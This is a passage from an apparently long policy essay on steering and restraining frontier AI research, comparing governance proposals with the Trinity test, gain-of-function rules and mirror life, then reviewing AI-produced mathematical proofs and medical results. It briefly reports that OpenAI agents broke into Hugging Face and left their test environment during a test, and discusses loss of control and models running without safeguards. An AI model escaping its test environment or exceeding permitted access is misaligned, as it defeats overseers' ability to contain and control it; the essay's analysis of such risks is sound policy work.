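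One argument for restraint is that harmful uses go ahead because no single person or organisation has to stop them. In a simple model of this problem, six organisations share responsibility equally, and the first can act only if the other five all cooperate, each with a 95% chance of doing so. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. With a veto, the share is 100% by assumption.

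The proposal does not fit AI well. When a laboratory puts a model online for anyone to download, it publishes the research and releases the product at the same time, so a committee that cannot block publication would have nothing left to veto. Sahoo and colleagues are inconsistent about this, because one of their sample rules requires a review before publication. A veto on use would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had licensed or sold the agents.

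### One antiviral system under the four designs

Suppose a company wants AI to design antiviral drugs. It could train a narrow model that ranks compounds for human chemists, or it could give a frontier model control of an automated laboratory. Later it would have to decide who may use the result. The general rules of each design suggest these answers:

| Decision | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues | Buterin | Sahoo and colleagues |
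|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a narrow model that ranks compounds | Allow, with ordinary oversight | Allow | Fund it | Allow |
| Let a general agent run the laboratory | Forbid without proof of control | Allow only behind a guardrail | Unclear | Allow the research |
| Let anyone download the narrow model | Depends on its particular dangers | Restrict if people could misuse it | Unclear | Allow, with conditions on use |
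| License the model to a weapons programme | Leave to other laws | Restrict | Oppose | Veto |

Everyone would accept the narrow model, because antiviral drugs are one of the clearest cases of protection, but they would disagree about the general agent. Under Aguirre's rules, the company would probably keep its chemists in charge, which would take longer but might still produce most of the drugs.

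Bengio's guardrail would matter most for risky experiments. To find out whether a virus can evolve resistance to a drug, virologists often grow the virus with the drug present, which can produce a resistant strain. An agent that aimed only to find a drug that stays effective might order that experiment on a dangerous virus. The guardrail would estimate the chance of the virus escaping the lab and stop the experiment if it was too high.

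Whether to let people download the model is the hardest decision. A model that has learned how molecules affect the body might also help somebody design a poison. Buterin's dislike of central control is a reason to release it, but his concern for defence is a reason to hold it back. Aguirre's three properties are little help, because the model could be narrow, fully under human control and still dangerous. A committee could refuse a weapons programme that asked for a licence, but it would never hear from an anonymous user who downloaded the model and ignored the conditions. To cover all these dangers, a government would need Aguirre's limits when companies build a system, biological safety checks before they release it and something like a veto over their choice of customers.

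### Who would choose the direction

Whoever decides which technologies count as protective would gain a lot of power, and well-informed people disagree about which ones qualify. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. He has also warned against some forms of geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) that others see as protection against global warming. Nielsen adds that the approach relies on more technology to fix the problems technology causes, which favours technical experts over everyone else. Aguirre's licences for chips would give officials even more direct power, because an official who could switch off a dangerous system could also switch off one belonging to a critic.

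The designers have partial answers. Aguirre suggests that several independent authorities might have to sign each licence. Sahoo and colleagues accept that governments have often suppressed inconvenient research in the name of national security. To prevent this, they would restrict the veto to narrow grounds, publish the reasons for each decision, allow appeals, and give votes to people from the communities most exposed to the harm. They say an imperfect veto is better than no control. But a captured veto could be worse than none if it blocked university research on protection while armies kept building weapons in their own laboratories.

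A few executives already choose what kinds of AI to build, without the public's consent. This is a good argument for public control over a small number of very dangerous projects, but a poor one for letting officials direct research in detail, where Polanyi's warning that planners cannot see the whole puzzle still applies. Nielsen wants independent people with different views to regularly reassess what counts as protective, which would at least make mistakes easier to correct.

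### Whether firms would pay for safer systems

Companies may have little interest in narrow tools. Aguirre thinks they pursue AGI because it could replace human workers and give the companies a large share of the world's $100 trillion yearly output. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today, which is more than any drug-design tool could be worth.

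Nielsen explains that markets reward safety when customers can see the danger and refuse to buy. After three Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could refuse to fly. Customers have much less reason to avoid a product whose risks fall on strangers or arrive years later. Goodwill does not solve this problem either. In another part of their model, Sahoo and colleagues let each institution weigh the prestige of restraint against the money it loses to less careful rivals. With their default numbers, every institution settles at 15% of full restraint. Although those numbers are invented, competition could plausibly weaken restraint in this way.

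Safer systems do receive some funding. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $600 million in 2025. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million in donations to develop his Scientist AI. By comparison, Aguirre estimates total investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Defenders of steering can reply that governments have made safer technologies profitable before. Solar power was too expensive to compete at first, but public support and growing sales brought the cost down. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time total shipments double, which means that ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%.

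As with solar power, subsidies would get more narrow AI systems built, but they would not make general ones less attractive. Solar panels could displace coal because they produce the same electricity, whereas a drug-design tool does not do the work of a general AI employee. Aguirre's liability rules would address this by making general systems more expensive. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so his plan depends on the cap to deal with the worst dangers.

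### When defence becomes a licence for everything

Laboratories could describe almost any advance as defensive, even a step towards superintelligence, because a more capable model can find more security flaws, design more vaccines and help with alignment research. Some people who make this argument are sincere. Nielsen, for example, is worried about superintelligence but has come to think it at least plausible that people will need it to defend themselves against other technologies.

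*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a more general argument for speed. In its model, large organisations defend with the newest science, while small dangerous groups have only science that is T years old. If science grows at a rate g per year, the defenders' advantage is (1 + g)ᵀ. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year puts the defenders 22% ahead, and growth of 4% puts them 48% ahead. If AI lets the small groups close half of the gap in capabilities, those leads shrink to about 10% and 19%, but faster growth still gives the defenders a larger lead.

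This argument is reasonable when applied to terrorists with old equipment. It does not apply to loss of control, because that danger would come from the large organisations with the newest systems. A better ratio of defence to attack also does not guarantee fewer deaths, since a new virus could spread around the world while the defenders were still making the vaccine.

Safety work can also encourage recklessness, as good brakes may encourage a driver to go faster. *Notes on risk compensation* models this effect for AI. If a laboratory has already fixed how capable its system will be, extra safety work by outsiders makes disaster less likely. If the laboratory can still change its plans, it may build a more capable system, offsetting some of the added safety.

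A simple example shows how safety work could fail to reduce the risk at all. Let C be the system's capability, S the amount of safety work and C/S the chance of disaster. The laboratory gains C if it succeeds and nothing if there is a disaster. Its expected gain is C × (1 − C/S), which is greatest when C is half of S. A laboratory that maximizes this gain doubles C whenever S doubles, so the chance of disaster stays at 50% however much safety work anyone does.

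The reply is to fund safety and limit capability together. If safety, S, is 100 and a law holds capability, C, at 20, the chance of disaster is 20%. Doubling the safety work then halves the chance to 10%, because the laboratory cannot respond by building a stronger system. A funder could apply the same idea to individual projects by asking which threat each one addresses and paying only for the least general system that can deal with it. A company that wanted money for antiviral drugs would have to explain why its chemists needed more than a narrow model.

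## How other useful but dangerous research was judged

Scientists in other fields have also had to decide whether research was worth endangering people outside the laboratory. Physicists decided this in 1945, before testing the first atomic bomb. Virologists and the US government have argued about it since 2011, when two laboratories made a deadly bird flu easier to catch. In 2024 a group of biologists publicly opposed building a new kind of bacterium that some of them had hoped to create.

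### The Trinity test

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. Heat from the bomb could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was alarmed. Years after the war, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the calculated odds had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

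Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether fusion started by a nuclear bomb could keep spreading through the atmosphere, instead of estimating the odds that it would. It could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. They compared the gains with the losses, deliberately setting the reaction rates for nitrogen very high, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still 1.6 times the gains, and only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

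Their surviving paper dates from August 1946, 13 months after the test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. At the end of it, the three physicists wrote that they could not rule out some more complicated way for air to burn, and that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had admitted in October 1945 that the first test was riskier than a later hydrogen bomb would be, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. The matter was not settled until 1979, when two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite even an ocean with 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as the real one.

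The chance that a risk calculation is wrong can matter more than the risk it gives. Suppose that in July 1945 there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious mistake and, if they had, one chance in a hundred that the air would burn. Those two figures alone give a risk of ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

The people who applied the rule were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no sign that they ever raised the question with the government's civilian leaders. Hitler did hear of a similar worry from the German side and was "plainly not delighted", according to a recollection in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At Los Alamos, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth.

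The physicists were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, but the test still harmed people. Radioactive fallout drifted over ranches and villages in New Mexico. The army had not warned the people who lived there, and Congress did not make them eligible for compensation until 2025.

### Making viruses easier to catch

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and which mutations would give warning of one. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that somebody would use the published method to make it.

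In December 2011 a board of experts that advises the US government asked two journals to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. Flu researchers then agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, though by only 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both were published by June. Because the viruses already existed when the board stepped in, it could advise only on what to publish.

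The government acted earlier the next time. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, spread more easily or cause worse disease. It also commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The analysis ran to more than 1,000 pages and described the benefits in words rather than numbers. For the risks, the firm lacked good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and gave no overall odds of a pandemic.

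The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing this work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in any year. Fouchier's figures implied less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even the critics' lower estimate was about three million times his, although both sides were studying the same kind of laboratory and could consult records of real accidents.

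The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted criteria for the riskiest projects. Independent experts had to find the work scientifically sound, its likely benefits had to justify its risks, and the laboratory had to show that it could work safely. Researchers also had to have no safer way to answer the same question equally well. These conditions were sensible, but the department's panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next several years. Critics complained that the agency paying for the research decided which projects the panel would see.

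A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised on the drafts, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

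The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is stricter. The federal government may no longer fund research that is likely to produce any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow. The seven include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and bringing back an extinct one. If a project might fall into this category, a single independent panel must confirm that it does not before the government can fund it. The panel's members must have no conflicts of interest, and each year they may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

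Under the 2017 criteria, officials weighed benefits against risks for each project. The new policy instead applies one judgment to a whole category of research, that the benefits clearly do not outweigh the dangers. But according to one of its footnotes, readers should weigh the harm against the possible benefit of new vaccines and treatments, so a researcher may struggle to tell whether a useful but dangerous experiment is banned.

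SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even scientists who wanted tighter rules have complained about the policy's wording. One of them, Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, gives some evidence that it could be too strict. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 and have not yet lifted the suspensions. About half of the projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

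*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a change from rules that covered a limited list of germs to a policy that covers research on any germ if the consequences could be bad enough. Laboratories can check a list quickly, but a list can't include organisms nobody has thought of yet.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* recounts that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to think of exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and that mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. The foundation awarded $4 million for work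 towards mirror cells that year. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that early enthusiasts expected mirror bacteria to be safe because they would hardly interact with other life.

By December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries had come to think that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, might spread around the world if they escaped and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Most had been sceptical at first, and some had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems identify germs largely by the shapes of their molecules and might respond only weakly to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would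 still find food, since common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

Adamala and colleagues considered ways to contain a mirror bacterium and found them inadequate. Designers could make it depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of living things. The benefits were also small. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would let work on mirror molecules continue but stop it at a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, well short of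 a living cell.

Some of the signatories write in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they are "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom and rarely ask for a ban. Kate Adamala had already halted her own research on mirror cells, according to ZME Science.

The call has worked fairly well so far. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The scientists who issued the warning know of nobody who is still trying to build a mirror bacterium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised countries to agree on limits well before mirror life becomes possible. The American policy of July 2026 then barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. These steps came at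 least a decade before anyone expects to be able to make a mirror organism.

Some scientists think the fear of mirror life is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist, argues in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably not survive well. Yet at a workshop in September 2025, Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome, which would build a mirror cell's proteins, might be a line that researchers should not cross. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records his remark and wide disagreement about the evidence.

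Researchers can settle some of these disputes safely by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without making anything alive. They cannot test the final step, making a living mirror organism, in the same way. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so rules that adapt to each new result would come too late.

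### The tests these cases share

The people who made these decisions asked similar questions, though not everyone asked all of them:

| Question | Trinity, 1945 | Pathogen criteria, 2017 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone rule out a catastrophe? | Almost, by calculation | No, and estimates differ by a factor of millions | No |
| Is the benefit large enough? | The project's leaders took it for granted | It must justify the risks | No |
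| Is there a safer route? | Not a condition | There must be none that works as well | Yes, for the useful molecules |
| Would an accident stay contained? | The fusion would, the fallout did not | The laboratory must show it can work safely | Probably not |
| Who reviews the decision? | The project's own physicists | Independent experts and a government panel | Researchers in the field, then outside bodies |

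If a regulator put the same questions to a company that wanted to train a new frontier model, the company could not rule out a catastrophe as Konopinski and his colleagues did. Nobody has a theory of how a more capable model will behave that is nearly as reliable as the physics of nitrogen. The regulator would have to rely on expert opinion, and some experts put the risk far above Compton's limit. Neel Nanda's estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction is more than 30,000 times as high. His estimate covers the whole technology rather than a single training run, but spreading 10% evenly over 50 runs would still leave a risk of 0.2% for each, about 700 times Compton's limit.

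The company could fairly reply that these are guesses, and that a model only slightly more capable than existing ones is unlikely to kill everybody. That is a good argument for small steps, but it needs evidence that the step is small, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

AI research has a much larger potential benefit than the work of Fouchier and Kawaoka, who hoped for earlier warning of one disease. A frontier model might help with hundreds. But the 2017 criteria applied to particular projects, so a reviewer who followed them would ask what a new model could do that existing models could not. Defenders of AI research usually describe what the whole technology might achieve, which is much more than one more training run would add. For a fair comparison, the reviewer would also have to count only the risk that the new model adds.

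Whether a safer route exists depends on how the company describes its goal. If the goal is general intelligence, no narrow system can substitute for it, and the company passes the test automatically. A biologist could pass just as easily by naming a mirror bacterium as the goal. Adamala and colleagues avoided this problem by asking what people wanted the bacterium for, and then whether chemists could provide that in another way. For a frontier model, a regulator would likewise ask whether a narrow system could produce new drugs or better software. The company would pass for some of these uses and fail for others, and it would probably name in its application the uses that are hardest to achieve with a narrow system.

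AI is easier to contain than bacteria in one respect, because a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. The company loses that power if it publishes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves) or if a thief copies them. Keeping a model on the company's own computers may not be enough either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The warning about removable safeguards applies to software too. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 already runs without some safeguards, and a thief who copied it would not have to pass the company's check.

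Frontier AI looks more like Trinity than like pathogen research in how little independent review it gets. In the United States, nobody outside the company has to approve a training run before it starts. A panel like the one for pathogens would be an improvement, but its ban on conflicts of interest would be hard to apply because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies or own shares in them. The mirror-life researchers were also judging their own field, but they were unusually credible because they were arguing against work that some of them had wanted to do.

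### No single experiment to approve

AI differs from these cases in several ways, most of which make it harder to govern. The American pathogen policy works mainly by withholding public money. Officials admit that they would need new laws to stop all such research, including privately funded work. Frontier AI depends on private investment, so a company could ignore a threat to withdraw its grants. The policy also would not stop somebody from designing a dangerous germ on a computer, because purely computational research is mostly exempt until a laboratory proposes to make the organism. However, the White House plans a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

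Money also makes restraint less likely. When biologists gave up mirror bacteria, no company was selling them and few careers depended on them. The same was broadly true in the 1970s, when scientists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under strict guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Asilomar is good evidence that a pause need not become a permanent ban, but weaker evidence that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would agree to pause.

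Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the moment when physicists set off the atomic bomb. A model becomes more capable during its first training, during later training on particular skills, and when engineers give it tools or let many copies work together. Thousands of people in competing companies contribute to these changes. A regulator who approved one large training run might therefore miss the change that made the system dangerous, but requiring approval for every change would halt ordinary software work.

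Mirror biologists have a milder form of this problem, because no one agrees on which step towards a mirror cell would be too dangerous. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 researchers, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should draw the line far enough before the final disaster that a small breach would not put the world at risk, while still allowing most of the useful work. He thinks this is easier for mirror life than for many technologies because the useful molecules are distinct from the dangerous bacteria. By contrast, the same frontier AI model may both design a vaccine and attack a hospital's computers.

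Aguirre's cap on computing power is an attempt to draw such a line for AI. Like the old list of germs, it is easy to check and likely to go out of date. A limit based on what a model can do would last longer, but it could be as vague as the rule that has held up the tuberculosis projects. Regulators could reasonably use a computing threshold to decide which companies must apply for a review, then use tests of ability to decide what happens next.

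The U.S. Government's pathogen policy requires researchers to keep checking their work after it has begun. If the work unexpectedly falls into the banned category, they must stop at once and tell the agency that funds them within 24 hours. A similar duty could apply to AI companies during training, testing and internal use. This would suit AI better than a single approval, because nobody can say in advance which step will be dangerous. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop and report as soon as it discovered that its agents had left the test environment.

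## What general AI systems have yielded so far

A reviewer judging the likely benefits of a new frontier model could start with what existing models have produced. Their most impressive results are in pure mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in hours or days without anyone running a trial.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

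The hypothesis is about a function that encodes the prime numbers. For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler found that multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p gives the same value as adding up 1/nˢ for every positive integer n. Riemann extended this function of s to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

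The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, 38,263 fewer than estimated. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if Riemann was right, the error for primes up to x is always less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) when x is above 2,657. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the number of primes. The new proof guarantees that the limit holds, even for numbers too large for any computer to check.

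*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first sets an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, across long intervals arbitrarily far along the number line. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would contradict this limit. The third rules out real parts below 1/2, because the zeros in question come in mirror-image pairs around 1/2. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which draws on much of modern number theory.

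Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write out every step of a proof so that a small program can check it against fixed rules of logic. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code filled 175,187 files and contained no comments. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was also a version in ordinary prose, which Alpöge first said ran to more than 250,000 pages. He then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

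The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof within a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they confirmed that the library stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted every step. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument.

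### Hundreds of other problems

The Riemann proof followed six months of other results. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once, by Retraction Watch's count, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of what it tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal in advanced mathematics. They very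 roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. A general proof is more likely to contain a method that people can reuse, since a counterexample can be a single strange object that refutes a conjecture and gives little other insight. Some of the October proofs clearly reused human methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

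In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

When the Riemann proof came out, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

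The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether such a thing is a proof at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem that does not rest on anybody's word. In principle, a mathematician can go back and check it alone.
2. It can do this only if people can follow it and share its ideas with one another.
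3. Nobody can follow the ideas in 17 million lines of code.
4. So the code lacks what makes a proof valuable, even if every line is correct.

The first premise is less damaging to Lean than it seems. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, and dozens of people did. They have to trust the checking programs, but those are short compared with the proof, and different people wrote them in different programming languages. Human readers are not obviously more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. At least one expert had been reading it for months. About ninety people then used coding agents to translate it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent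 to the hypothesis.

Mathematicians also accept theorems that no single person fully understands. A commenter on Persiflage's blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over hundreds of papers. The comparison is imperfect, because each of those papers had at least one author who understood it, while for much of the Riemann proof there was no such person.

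*On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* distinguishes between a proof's ability to convince people that a claim is true and its ability to help them understand why. This distinction settles much of the dispute. Alpöge's code convinces people about as well as anything ever has, but by the end of November it had done very little to help them understand. De Toffoli and Duede are right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong, because knowing that something is true can be valuable even to people who don't know why.

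For example, in 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's code proves that version, so we now know the test always works. As Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had proved hundreds of other results by assuming the hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally.

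This gain is real but smaller than it sounds, because nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis. In March, Tao said mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If so, most of the value is in the ideas, which people have yet to extract.

### How mathematicians digest a proof

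Tao had described this situation four months before it arose, in a July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, absorbing it into other mathematicians' work, and eventually including it in textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, so he expects a backlog of proofs awaiting the other three. He considers the last stage the most valuable, partly because many applications become possible only when people have fully understood the theory.

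He proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, Alpöge released the Riemann proof too early, and the mathematician Brian Conrad called the release "frankly completely outrageous".

Persiflage disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but now somebody can find one first and let everyone study it afterwards. Persiflage concludes that "now the work on RH can begin."

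So far events have favoured Persiflage. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines in 300,000, and in 76,000 for a more compact edition. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, though it rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On December 1 Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. None of this could have happened if Alpöge had kept the code to himself until he had mastered it.

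Readers may also get better at following AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with human ones and finds that AI tends to rebuild arguments from the foundations where a person would cite a known shortcut. This makes the proofs harder to follow, but readers who expect it can partly adjust.

AI systems wrote much of this explanatory material, and Tao warns that they can make a proof too smooth. Human authors usually struggle visibly with the hard steps, which shows readers where to slow down. An AI explanation may also differ from the argument that the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written one. Anyone who studied the written proof would have learned an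 argument that no computer had verified.

### What the proofs do for the case from knowledge

Tao's lecture also helps explain why a count of solved problems can mislead. People who solved a hard problem once usually also developed a technique, taught it to students and eventually wrote a textbook, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of how much people understood. It is a much worse measure when a company can solve problems without doing the rest. Thirty-two famous problems in six months is eight times the old record for a whole year, but human understanding of mathematics has not grown nearly as fast.

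Someone who values knowledge for its own sake can therefore count only part of this as a gain so far. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis counts, since people now know something they had wondered about for 167 years. The rest will count only if people read it. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that mathematicians ultimately want understanding and not just true statements. If that is right, the research has so far produced a great deal of material that people could learn from. Even this is more than Flexner or Polanyi could have hoped for from a commercial laboratory.

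Human understanding matters less to the argument that values knowledge as a means to other benefits. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He has no doubt that some uses would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas. He adds that people could instead leave AI models to both understand and apply them. Somebody might then benefit from a theorem that no human has ever understood. But people would also depend on systems whose reasoning they could not follow, which is one of the fears of critics of AI research.

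Yates compares the practical importance of the Riemann proof to that of understanding the atom before nuclear power. The comparison is apt for the risks too, since understanding the atom also led to nuclear weapons. General models have already found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and attackers could use these weaknesses as well as defenders.

### Drugs and clinics

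New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tries to confirm this in a much larger number of patients. These are some of the most informative results for AI in medicine, with the kind of system that produced each:

| Drug or tool | Kind of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Physics simulation with machine learning | Met its main goals in two phase 3 trials (2025) |
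| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | Narrow | Promising in a small phase 2 trial (2025) |
| REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain | Narrow | Dropped after a phase 2 trial (2025) |
| BEN-2293, for eczema | Narrow | No better than a placebo in phase 2 (2023) |
| Reading breast scans | Narrow | 29% more cancers found in a large trial (2025) |
| Ripasudil, an existing eye drug, for a form of blindness | General language models | Promising in cells in a laboratory (2025) |
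| Advice to clinicians in Kenya | Frontier model | Fewer errors (2025) |

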